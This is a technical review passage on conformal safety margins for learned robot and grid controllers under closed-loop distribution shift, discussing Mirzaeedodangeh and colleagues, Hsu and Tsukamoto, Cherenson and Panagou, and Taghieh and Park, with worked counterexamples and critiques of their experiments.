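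The margin settled near 0.78 metres after a few episodes, and coverage held throughout. Without the added allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in early episodes. The same thing happened to the invented robot with the negative slope, probably for the same reason. A car with a very wide margin barely disturbs the pedestrian, so the measured errors are tiny. The next plan is based on those errors, so the car passes close by and triggers the push that the predictor leaves out.

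The coverage that collapsed is the probability that the pedestrian stays within the margin around the predicted path. The safety claim assumes the pedestrian stays there, but a pedestrian who leaves by moving away from the car is in no danger. The experiment therefore shows that the error bound fails without an allowance, but the coverage figure does not measure how many collisions follow.

The pedestrian study is also weaker evidence for the theorem than for the update rule. The 2025 version acknowledges that κ was sometimes above 1 in the experiments. The researchers estimated κ locally in each episode, treated it as a tuning parameter, and report no value for this study. The simulated pedestrian also favoured the method, because the car's push on the pedestrian varies smoothly as long as the car keeps its distance.

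Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues include a quadcopter study in the version they published in June 2026 at L4DC, a conference on learning and control. The study used 200 runs per episode and κ = 0.6. No collisions occurred under any of the update rules they compared, including the one without an allowance, so the study cannot show that the allowance makes flight safer. Even zero collisions in 200 runs is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 1.5%.

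With κ = 0.6, the factor in the convergence theorem is 3, so the theorem allows the distance from the fixed point to triple in each episode. When the margin is shrinking, the factor is 0.75, which would explain good behaviour in a study that starts from the safe side. Batches of 200 runs also let a few extreme flights determine the margin, because at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the correction is so large that the bound is the 198th smallest error.

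### Starting margins, fixed plans and fresh runs

The method assumes an initial margin r_0 that is safe before any data are collected. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for every plan the car might follow. This margin protects the people who meet the car in episode 0. The guarantees for later episodes don't depend on it, because the proof for π_{j+1} uses only the runs under π_j and doesn't require r_j to have been sufficient. Their 2026 paper therefore allows an unsafe start. A very cautious r_0 can still leave the robot unable to move in a crowd.

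The theorem covers plans that the car fixes at the start and carries out without using new observations. Model predictive control replans at every step. If the pedestrian steps aside, the controls change, and the pedestrian then reacts to the changed controls. The engineer can no longer compute the difference Δu between two policies from two plans, because it depends on what the pedestrian does. The analysis would need another constant for how strongly the controller reacts to what it observes. The theorem also doesn't cover the quadcopters, because a feedback filter corrected their commands during flight.

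A fixed plan is also specific to one scene. In the 2025 study, the pedestrian started from the same point in every run, and only the noise differed. A delivery robot meets a new scene on every trip. An engineer could treat the scene as part of the random draw, but β_T and L_U would then have to hold in all scenes.

Every episode requires new, independent runs under an unchanged policy, so five episodes of 1,000 runs need 5,000 encounters. On a single street, the robot would soon meet the same residents again. Their responses would not be independent, and those who had learned how the robot behaves would no longer have the same impulses under the old and new policies.

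### A constant that grows with the horizon

β_T can become enormous. Suppose a car moves at exactly the velocity its controls command, in steps of a tenth of a second, so that L_xx = 1 and L_xu = 0.1. Suppose also that a one-metre difference in the car's position shifts the pedestrian's next position by at most 5 centimetres, and that an existing difference in the pedestrian's position grows by at most 5% per step. With L_yu = 0, the formula gives

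β_T ≈ 3.3 for 20 steps, 52 for 50 steps and 1,300 for 100 steps.

Changing the planned speed by 0.1 metres per second moves the car by at most half a metre over five seconds, but the allowance for the pedestrian would be 5.2 metres. The allowance is this large because the formula assumes that every small difference grows as fast as it can at every step, which doesn't happen with real pedestrians. κ would stay below 1 over those 50 steps only if the plan's velocities changed by at most about 2 centimetres per second for each metre of margin.

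Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore propose estimating the constants. In the 2025 experiments, they changed the plan slightly in both directions and compared the pedestrian's simulated paths. In the later version, they recommend computing plans and paths for a grid of margins and taking the steepest slope between any two points. They cite a result that such estimates are upper bounds with probability 1−δ_β if the data are dense enough. The confidence in the safety claim then drops from 1−δ to 1−δ−δ_β.

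This method works in a simulator, which can replay the same random impulses for different plans. On a real street, an engineer can't replay a pedestrian's behavior, and a grid of margins would include some not yet known to be safe. If the measurements are free of noise, the steepest slope between sampled points also can't exceed the true constant. Unless the engineer adds an allowance for the gaps in the grid, any error therefore makes the estimate too low, which is unsafe.

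Each new episode provides a check on κ. If κ is large enough, the true quantiles at two margins differ by at most κ times the difference between the margins, so κ is too small if the measured quantiles differ by more than this limit plus sampling error. Passing the check doesn't prove that κ is large enough, because the errors may change faster at margins that nobody has tried, or for pedestrians whose errors don't affect the quantile.

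### Waiting or crossing

A pedestrian who either waits or crosses violates the assumption. Someone is always close to switching between the two, and a tiny change in the car's approach then changes that person's position by several metres. No finite L_yx can bound this jump. The proof needs an M that holds for every pedestrian, so it doesn't apply even though these pedestrians are rare.

In the earlier example with evenly spread switching points, an extra centimetre of margin affects only 1% of encounters, but the sensitivity bound requires an allowance of 1.2 metres, the full effect of a switch. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = 0.01 would handle the same change by taking the 91% quantile instead of the 90% quantile. The engineer would have to know how densely the switching points lie and keep each update below 10 centimetres, since ρ must remain smaller than α.

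Wang and colleagues suggest a separate constant for each region, so that a large constant at a crossing does not widen the bounds elsewhere. These constants limit the change in the distribution of errors, not the change for each individual, so they can stay finite if the probability of crossing varies smoothly with the car's approach, even though each decision is abrupt.

The proof that L_U exists requires a convex problem with a unique, well-behaved solution, which excludes planners that switch abruptly between passing on the left and on the right. The implicit solver does not need L_U. If the best plan switches from left to right at some margin, every margin beyond that point has a large allowance and will usually fail the check. The robot then stays safe but may be unable to move past the switch to a less cautious margin.

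### Failure probabilities over many episodes

The guarantee applies to each episode separately. With δ = 0.05, adding up the failure probabilities of ten episodes guarantees only a 50% chance that all ten bounds have the promised coverage. To repair this, an engineer who plans twenty episodes can divide δ by twenty. With 1,000 runs per episode, this moves the bound only from the 939th to the 955th smallest error.

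The other failure probability, α, applies to every run. At 90% coverage, about 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians in each episode may stray beyond the margin. Not all of them will violate the safety distance, but the theorem doesn't rule out a violation in any of these cases. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces the number to about ten per episode. Each episode would then need about 15,000 runs with the Hoeffding correction that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, whereas about 300 could be enough with the exact binomial rule.

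## Errors in the controller's own dynamics model, for one robot and for teams, 2025–2026

A robot can cause a closed-loop distribution shift even when it meets no pedestrians, because changing its safety margin changes where it goes and what commands it receives. The relevant errors are then in the robot's own dynamics model, which engineers often learn from data.

### Adding the model error to the constraint

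Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, call their treatment of such errors conformal robustness. The true motion is ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the control input. The engineer doesn't know f and uses a learned model f̂ instead. The score of a run is the largest model error along it:

s = the maximum of |f(x_t, u_t) − f̂(x_t, u_t)| over all times t in the run.

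The conformal quantile of these scores becomes the margin r. If x is a position, r is a speed rather than a distance.

For safety, they use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. The controller may choose any input that satisfies

∇h · f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ |∇h| · r,

where ∇h is the gradient of h and γ is a positive constant. A model error of size r can change the rate at which h changes by at most |∇h|·r, and the right-hand side sets aside that much. If the error stays within r for the whole run, the true rate of change of h is therefore at least −γh. This gives h(x_t) ≥ h(x_0)·e^(−γt), so h never becomes negative.

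Suppose x is the distance to a wall, the model is ẋ = u, and h(x) = x. The constraint is then u ≥ r − γx. With no margin (r = 0), the robot may approach the wall at up to γx, a limit that falls to zero at the wall. With r = 0.2 metres per second and γ = 0.5 per second, the limit reaches zero 40 centimetres from the wall, and the robot must back away if it is any closer.

The same margin works for stability. A control Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and the controller must make it decrease at a rate of at least cV. Hsu and Tsukamoto require the model to predict an additional decrease of |∇V|·r, so V still decreases at the required rate if the model's error is at most r. With c = 0.5 per second, V falls to 8% of its initial value within five seconds. They simulated an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, adaptive cruise control and a car avoiding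 a collision.

Hsu and Tsukamoto's guarantee assumes that the new run's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores. They allow the control inputs to differ from run to run, but exchangeability can still fail because the new inputs come from a controller built with the margin r, and no calibration run used that controller. The guarantee therefore needs the fixed policy that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) describe, which already enforces the margin that calibration will return. Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest that weighted or online conformal methods could relax the exchangeability assumption, but they leave the proofs to future work.

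### A margin that pushes the wrong way

The one-dimensional counterexample by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues shows what can happen without such a policy. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and runs start at a random point between 0 and 1. The model and the true dynamics are

model: ẋ = u; truth: ẋ = −(1+x)u.

The model error is the difference between them, which has size (2+x)·|u|.

The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3. The model predicts that x will fall, but in reality x rises, following x_t = (1+x_0)·e^(0.3t) − 1, so every calibration run is safe. The error is largest at the end of the run, when x is largest. After T = 2 time units, the score is

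s = 0.3 · (1 + (1+x_0)·e^0.6),

which lies between 0.85 and 1.39 depending on the starting point. For α = 0.1, the bound is the score of a run that starts at 0.9:

r = 0.3 · (1 + 1.9 × 1.822) ≈ 1.34.

The engineer now builds a controller that stays as close as possible to u = −0.3 while satisfying the barrier constraint. With γ = 0.5, the constraint is u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x, which requires an input of at least 0.84 for every x between 0 and 1. Such an input moves the state towards the boundary at a speed of at least 1.34, although under the model it would move the state away. A run that starts at x = 1 leaves the safe set after about 0.63 time units, and runs that start at smaller x leave sooner.

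The error bound also fails on every new run, because the error is already at least 2.5 at the first instant, while the largest possible calibration score was 1.39. Coverage is therefore zero, although it was 90% on the calibration runs and all of those runs were safe.

The model has the sign of the control effect wrong, so a more cautious controller pushes harder in the wrong direction. With no margin, the same controller would have been safe. Its input would be the larger of −0.3 and −0.5x, which is never positive inside the safe set, so x could not fall. The error bound would still fail, but coverage is sufficient for safety, not necessary.

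Increasing the margin r doesn't help, because the error at the start of a run is at least the smaller of 2r and 3r − 1.5, and both exceed r once r is above 0.75. Smaller margins also fail, because the error exceeds them in more than 10% of runs. No margin therefore covers the errors that occur when this system uses it, and neither recalibrating nor allowing for the shift can produce one that does.

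Repeated recalibration can settle when the fault is milder. Suppose a robot's motors deliver only 70% of the commanded speed, so the true dynamics are ẋ = 0.7u and the error is 0.3·|u|. Where the barrier constraint determines the command, each extra metre per second of margin then adds only 0.3 metres per second of error. In general, if the true dynamics are ẋ = (1−a)u, the error changes by |a| per unit of margin. When |a| is below 1, 1−a is positive and the model has the right sign, so for models of this simple kind the condition κ < 1 rules out a wrong sign. In the counterexample, a is 2+x, so κ is at least 2.

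A wrong sign would be easy to spot in the calibration data, where the model predicts every time that x will fall and x rises instead. But a conformal score keeps only the size of the error, so you can't tell from the margin of 1.34 whether the error comes from a steady wind, which no command would change, or from the command itself.

### A sensitivity bound for feedback controllers

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the guarantee with the update rule from their pedestrian study, including its allowance of κ per unit change of the margin. Unlike the car in that study, a barrier controller computes its input from the current state, so the derivation of κ has to account for feedback.

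They compare two runs from the same starting state, one under margin r and one under margin r′. The dynamics are deterministic, so the starting state is the only source of chance. Let D be the largest difference between the two policies' commands at any single state. The states drift apart because of this difference, and they drift further because each controller then reacts to a different state. Let L_x and L_u limit how much the true motion changes per unit of state and per unit of input, let L_π limit how much the command changes per unit of state, and let Λ = L_x + L_u·L_π. Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about quantities that grow in proportion to their size, gives

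gap at time t ≤ (L_u/Λ) · (e^(Λt) − 1) · D.

The model error changes by at most L_εx per unit of state and L_εu per unit of input. The score therefore changes by at most β_T·D, where

β_T = L_εu + (L_εx + L_εu·L_π) · (L_u/Λ) · (e^(ΛT) − 1).

If the commands change by at most L_U per unit of margin, κ is again β_T·L_U.

The exponential makes long runs a problem. If L_x is 0, the constants L_u, L_π and L_U are all 1, and the model error changes by only 0.1 per unit of state or input, then κ is 0.44 for a one-second run, 1.4 for two seconds and 30 for five.

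This growth can be an artefact of the formula. A controller that applies u = −x to a system with ẋ = u pulls all runs towards zero, so two runs whose commands differ by D at every state never end up more than D apart. The formula allows a gap of 147·D after five seconds, because it uses only the strength of the controller's reaction, here 1, and treats that reaction as though it pushed the runs apart. Feedback is the usual way to keep a real system predictable, but here it makes the bound larger. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues concede that the bound can be conservative and again suggest estimating β_T from data.

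The derivation also needs a compact (closed and bounded) region that contains every run under every margin the update might produce. The constants have to hold only inside this region, which is a much weaker requirement than holding everywhere. But the engineer has to specify the region before the robot has run with those margins, and so must already know roughly where an imperfectly modelled system will go.

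The controller's commands also have to vary smoothly with the state and the margin. At every instant, the controller solves a quadratic program to find the input closest to a desired one, subject to linear constraints. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive L_π and L_U from standard regularity conditions on this problem. One condition is that the constraints active at the solution have independent directions. This fails in a gap between two facing obstacles, where one constraint pushes the robot left and the other pushes it right. If the margin grows further, no input satisfies both constraints.

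Another condition, strict complementarity, requires every active constraint (one that holds with equality at the solution) to have a positive Lagrange multiplier. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the multiplier is zero at the moment a constraint becomes active, which happens whenever a safety controller nears an obstacle. The proof does not need this condition, because a strictly convex objective and independent constraints already make the solution vary smoothly enough.

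### A pendulum, a maze and a quadcopter

The 2026 paper has three simulated case studies. The first uses Hsu and Tsukamoto's inverted pendulum with a cruder learned model. The second sends a point robot through a maze of 17 round obstacles. Near the obstacles, an unmodelled effect rotates the robot's commanded velocity by 10 to 32 degrees. Both studies use 200 calibration runs per episode and a coverage target of 90%. The last column of the table gives the share of final-episode runs that were stable (for the pendulum) or collision-free (for the maze).

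| Study | Rule for the margin | Final margin | Coverage | Stable or safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No margin | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Pendulum | Calibrated once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Recalibrated, no allowance | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Recalibrated with allowance | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Maze | Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
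| Maze | Recalibrated, no allowance | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Maze | Recalibrated with allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The pendulum shows that closed-loop shift can be negligible. Its three calibrated margins differ by about 0.001, and a single calibration was enough. Hsu and Tsukamoto chose this system to demonstrate the single-calibration method.

In the maze, the margin from a single calibration covered only 67% of the runs. The errors are tightly bunched, so a margin just 0.13 metres per second larger would cover almost all the runs. The maze results are good evidence that the error bound needs repair, but they don't show that the repair prevents collisions, because none of the three calibrated controllers hit anything.

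The difference between the last two rows is also hard to attribute to the theory. Once a margin stops changing, the allowance is zero, so both rules have the same fixed point, but they respond differently to sampling noise. With κ = 0.3, the rule with an allowance raises the margin by 1.43 times any measured shortfall and lowers it by only 0.77 times any measured excess. Random errors in the quantile therefore tend to keep the margin slightly above the fixed point, which probably explains part of the extra coverage.

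The paper gives no derivation for the κ of 0.3, and the Grönwall formula could not have produced it. The maze runs last 12 seconds and the robot steers towards its goal with a gain of 0.6 per second. These two numbers alone make the factor (L_u/Λ)·(e^(ΛT) − 1) at least 2,200. For κ to be 0.3, the model error would have to be almost independent of the robot's position and commands, but in this maze it depends on both. The measured quantiles are consistent with the chosen value. Calibration gave about 2.75 with no margin and 2.25 with a margin of 2.75, an average slope of −0.18, though the slope could be steeper somewhere between these two points.

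In the third study, a quadcopter flies through a corridor formed by columns with a radius of two metres. Its model ignores damping and collisions. Here a wide margin makes the errors larger, because the quadcopter keeps stopping in front of areas it may not enter, and the model predicts abrupt changes of speed poorly. At the initial margin of 2, the quadcopters tried to avoid the corridor. A single calibration reduced the margin to 0.671, but this was still too wide and they got stuck. Recalibrating with the allowance eventually produced a margin at which they passed through and kept the required distance.

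The quadcopter study used κ = 0.6, again without a derivation, and its own data show that this value cannot hold for all margins. With no margin, the quadcopters crashed into the columns and the error quantile was about 250. With a margin of 2, the quantile was 0.671. A single κ covering both margins would have to be at least 125. A κ of 0.6 can be valid only for margins wide enough to prevent crashes, and the engineer has to know where that range begins. The pendulum study used 0.8, so only the maze met the condition κ < 1/3 under which the paper proves that sampling errors stay under control.

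### Teams with a margin for each class of robot

When robots work together, their errors within a mission are dependent because the robots carry the same load or exchange estimates. A new margin for one robot also changes the behaviour of the others. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Daniel Cherenson and Dimitra Panagou extend the update rule to this case and call the result multi-agent interactive conformal prediction (MA-ICP).

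They divide the robots into classes, such as ground vehicles and drones, and give each class its own margin. After a mission, every robot reports its largest error. The engineer decides in advance how many robots per class may exceed their margin. If none may, the mission's score for a class is the largest error reported in that class, and if one may, it is the second largest. Each mission then supplies one score per class, and the robots within a mission can depend on each other in any way. This leaves less calibration data, since 300 missions with five drones each give 300 calibration scores instead of 1,500.

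Permitting violations weakens the guarantee for each robot. If one of three ground vehicles is allowed to exceed its margin, 90% coverage for the mission guarantees only 60% coverage (0.9 × 2/3) for a ground vehicle picked at random.

The new margins r_c have to satisfy, for every class c,

r_c ≥ q_c + κ_c · |r − r_old|,

where q_c is the measured quantile for the class and |r − r_old| is the distance between the new and old lists of margins. This distance couples the classes: if the ground vehicles' margin changes, the drones need an allowance too, even if their own margin stays the same. Among all lists that satisfy the constraints, the method picks one with small margins and a small change from the old list. As with a single robot, coverage then holds for each class with a stated confidence over the calibration missions.

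The robots can do all this by communicating only with their neighbours. To find a quantile, each robot starts with a guess and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' guesses, nudging it slightly towards the value with the right rank. The guesses may still be too low after a limited number of rounds, so the robots count how many scores lie at or below a candidate value and raise it until the count is high enough. The result is never below the true order statistic, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how far the averaging has converged.

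### Derived and chosen sensitivities

In the first of three simulated applications, three light-lift and three heavy-lift drones carry a load together. The score is the difference, in newtons, between the force a drone commands and the force it delivers. A drone class with a larger margin takes a smaller share of the load, so the margins affect the errors.

Cherenson and Panagou derive the sensitivities for this system by bounding, in turn, how much a change in margins alters the division of the load over five rounds of communication, how much the altered forces move the drones, and how much both affect the force errors. This gives κ = 0.106 for the light-lift class and 0.324 for the heavy-lift class. In pairs of simulated missions with the same random disturbances but different margins, the scores never changed by more than these constants allow. This is the only case study in either paper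 whose constants come from a written derivation.

After five updates with 500 missions each, the margins had fallen from 1.5 newtons for both classes to 0.159 and 1.481 newtons. Coverage was 99.93% for the light-lift drones and 96.11% for the heavy-lift ones, against a target of 90%. With no margin, coverage was zero for both. The largest position error in a mission fell from 10.5 to 7.7 centimetres on average, while the root-mean-square error rose slightly, from 5.3 to 5.6 centimetres.

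The derivation depends on hard limits on the force errors, which the simulation's designers knew. A heavy-lift drone carries up to about 5.6 newtons under the initial division of the load. Its force can be off by up to 25% of that, or 1.4 newtons, and smaller effects add to this error. Someone who knew these limits could have set a safe margin of roughly 1.7 newtons without calibration. Calibration reduced the margin only a little for the heavy-lift class, but much more for the light-lift class, for which the same reasoning gives a margin of about half a newton.

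The second application is closer to the barrier controllers above. Teams of three ground vehicles and three drones keep a circular formation while steering around six obstacles, and the score is the error of each robot's acceleration model. The margins start at 1.35 metres per second squared for the ground vehicles and 1.40 for the drones, and the sensitivities are 9.4 and 10.3, respectively. Cherenson and Panagou state these sensitivities without deriving them, as they do the values of 1.6 and 11.6 in their third application, tracking a moving target.

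As with one robot, when κ is above 1 and a class's quantile exceeds its margin, the margin has to grow, but no list of margins satisfies the update's constraints. The algorithm then returns to the initial margins.

This fallback is sound only if the initial margins give 90% coverage, which the theorem assumes for every iteration. The earlier method for a single robot could start from an unsafe margin, but MA-ICP with large constants needs the engineer to supply a valid margin, which it then reduces carefully.

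The margins shrink slowly. If both shrink by the same amount, each update can remove only about 6% or 7% of the gap between margin and quantile when the constants are near 10. Ten updates would close about half of the gap if the quantiles stayed the same. This slow shrinkage also keeps the margins well above the quantiles, so the fallback is rare.

In the formation study, MA-ICP kept coverage above 90% for both classes over ten updates of 300 missions. When Cherenson and Panagou removed the allowance by setting both sensitivities to zero, coverage fell below the target after the first update and more robots collided. The maze experiment had not linked a missing allowance to physical harm. With a variant that updated each robot separately and ignored changes in the other robots' margins, coverage for the drones fell below the target after the fifth iteration.

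The comparison shows that dropping straight to the measured quantile is unsafe here. It doesn't show that 9.4 and 10.3 are true upper limits, since any rule that reduced the margins this slowly might have kept coverage above 90% for ten updates. An unexplained constant of 10 is still less worrying than one of 0.3, because overstating the sensitivity reduces performance but doesn't lose the guarantee, as understating it would.

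### A grid controller calibrated with its margin off

*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (Taghieh and Park, 2026) applies conformal robustness to a power grid. After a short circuit or the loss of a line, every generator's frequency has to stay within half a hertz of normal. The controller predicts these frequencies from recorded data and a linear model fitted to the undamaged grid, so its errors are largest just after a fault, when good predictions matter most.

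They therefore let the margin vary. A recurrent neural network takes the latest 15 measurements and estimates how large the prediction error will be. The score of a simulated scenario is the largest ratio of actual to estimated error, and the margin is the network's estimate multiplied by the conformal quantile of these scores. If the margin fits inside the half-hertz band for all three generators and the controller finds a plan that respects the margin, the controller certifies that the next frequency sample will be within the band. Otherwise it issues no certificate.

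Taghieh and Park collected the calibration errors with the margin set to zero, but the deployed controller uses the margin and so applies different inputs. They acknowledge that exchangeability therefore holds only approximately for the deployed system, and rely on a test to check coverage. The errors stayed within the margin throughout 38 of 42 test scenarios (90.5%), against a target of 95%. With 41 calibration scenarios, a valid method would miss four or more test scenarios about 19% of the time, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

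The closed-loop shift can explain only some of the coverage failures. In their runs of the same 42 scenarios with the margin off, the learned margin covered the error one step ahead in 39. Coverage of all four certified steps can't be higher than that, so at least three scenarios would have failed even without the change of policy. Switching the margin on added at most one failure.

The controller certified 47% of the instants in the test scenarios, and no certified instant was followed by a frequency outside the band. The margin failed in four scenarios, but only at instants without a certificate. A constant margin, calibrated in the same way, covered all 42 scenarios but was too wide to certify any instant.

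False certificates appeared only in a separate test outside the calibrated range of events. After a fault permanently disconnected one particular line, four consecutive certified instants were followed by violations, with deviations of up to 0.64 hertz. The margin there was about 0.1 hertz, while the largest error was between 0.12 and 0.25 hertz. The damaged grid caused this shift, not the controller's use of the margin.

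Adding the learned margin to the corrected predictions increased the number of violations of the band in the test scenarios from 313 to 356. During a fault, at least one generator often cannot meet the tightened limit, and the program then relaxes the limits for all three together, including those whose frequency is swinging most.

Taghieh and Park could test the deployed system on new scenarios, as an engineer can at the end of a recalibration loop. If the margin held in all 59 of 59 new scenarios while the controller was using it, they could claim 95% coverage with 95% confidence. Each scenario has about 180 control steps, and each step takes about a second to compute, so the test would take roughly three hours. A second per step is too slow for a real grid, which would need a new input every 19 milliseconds.
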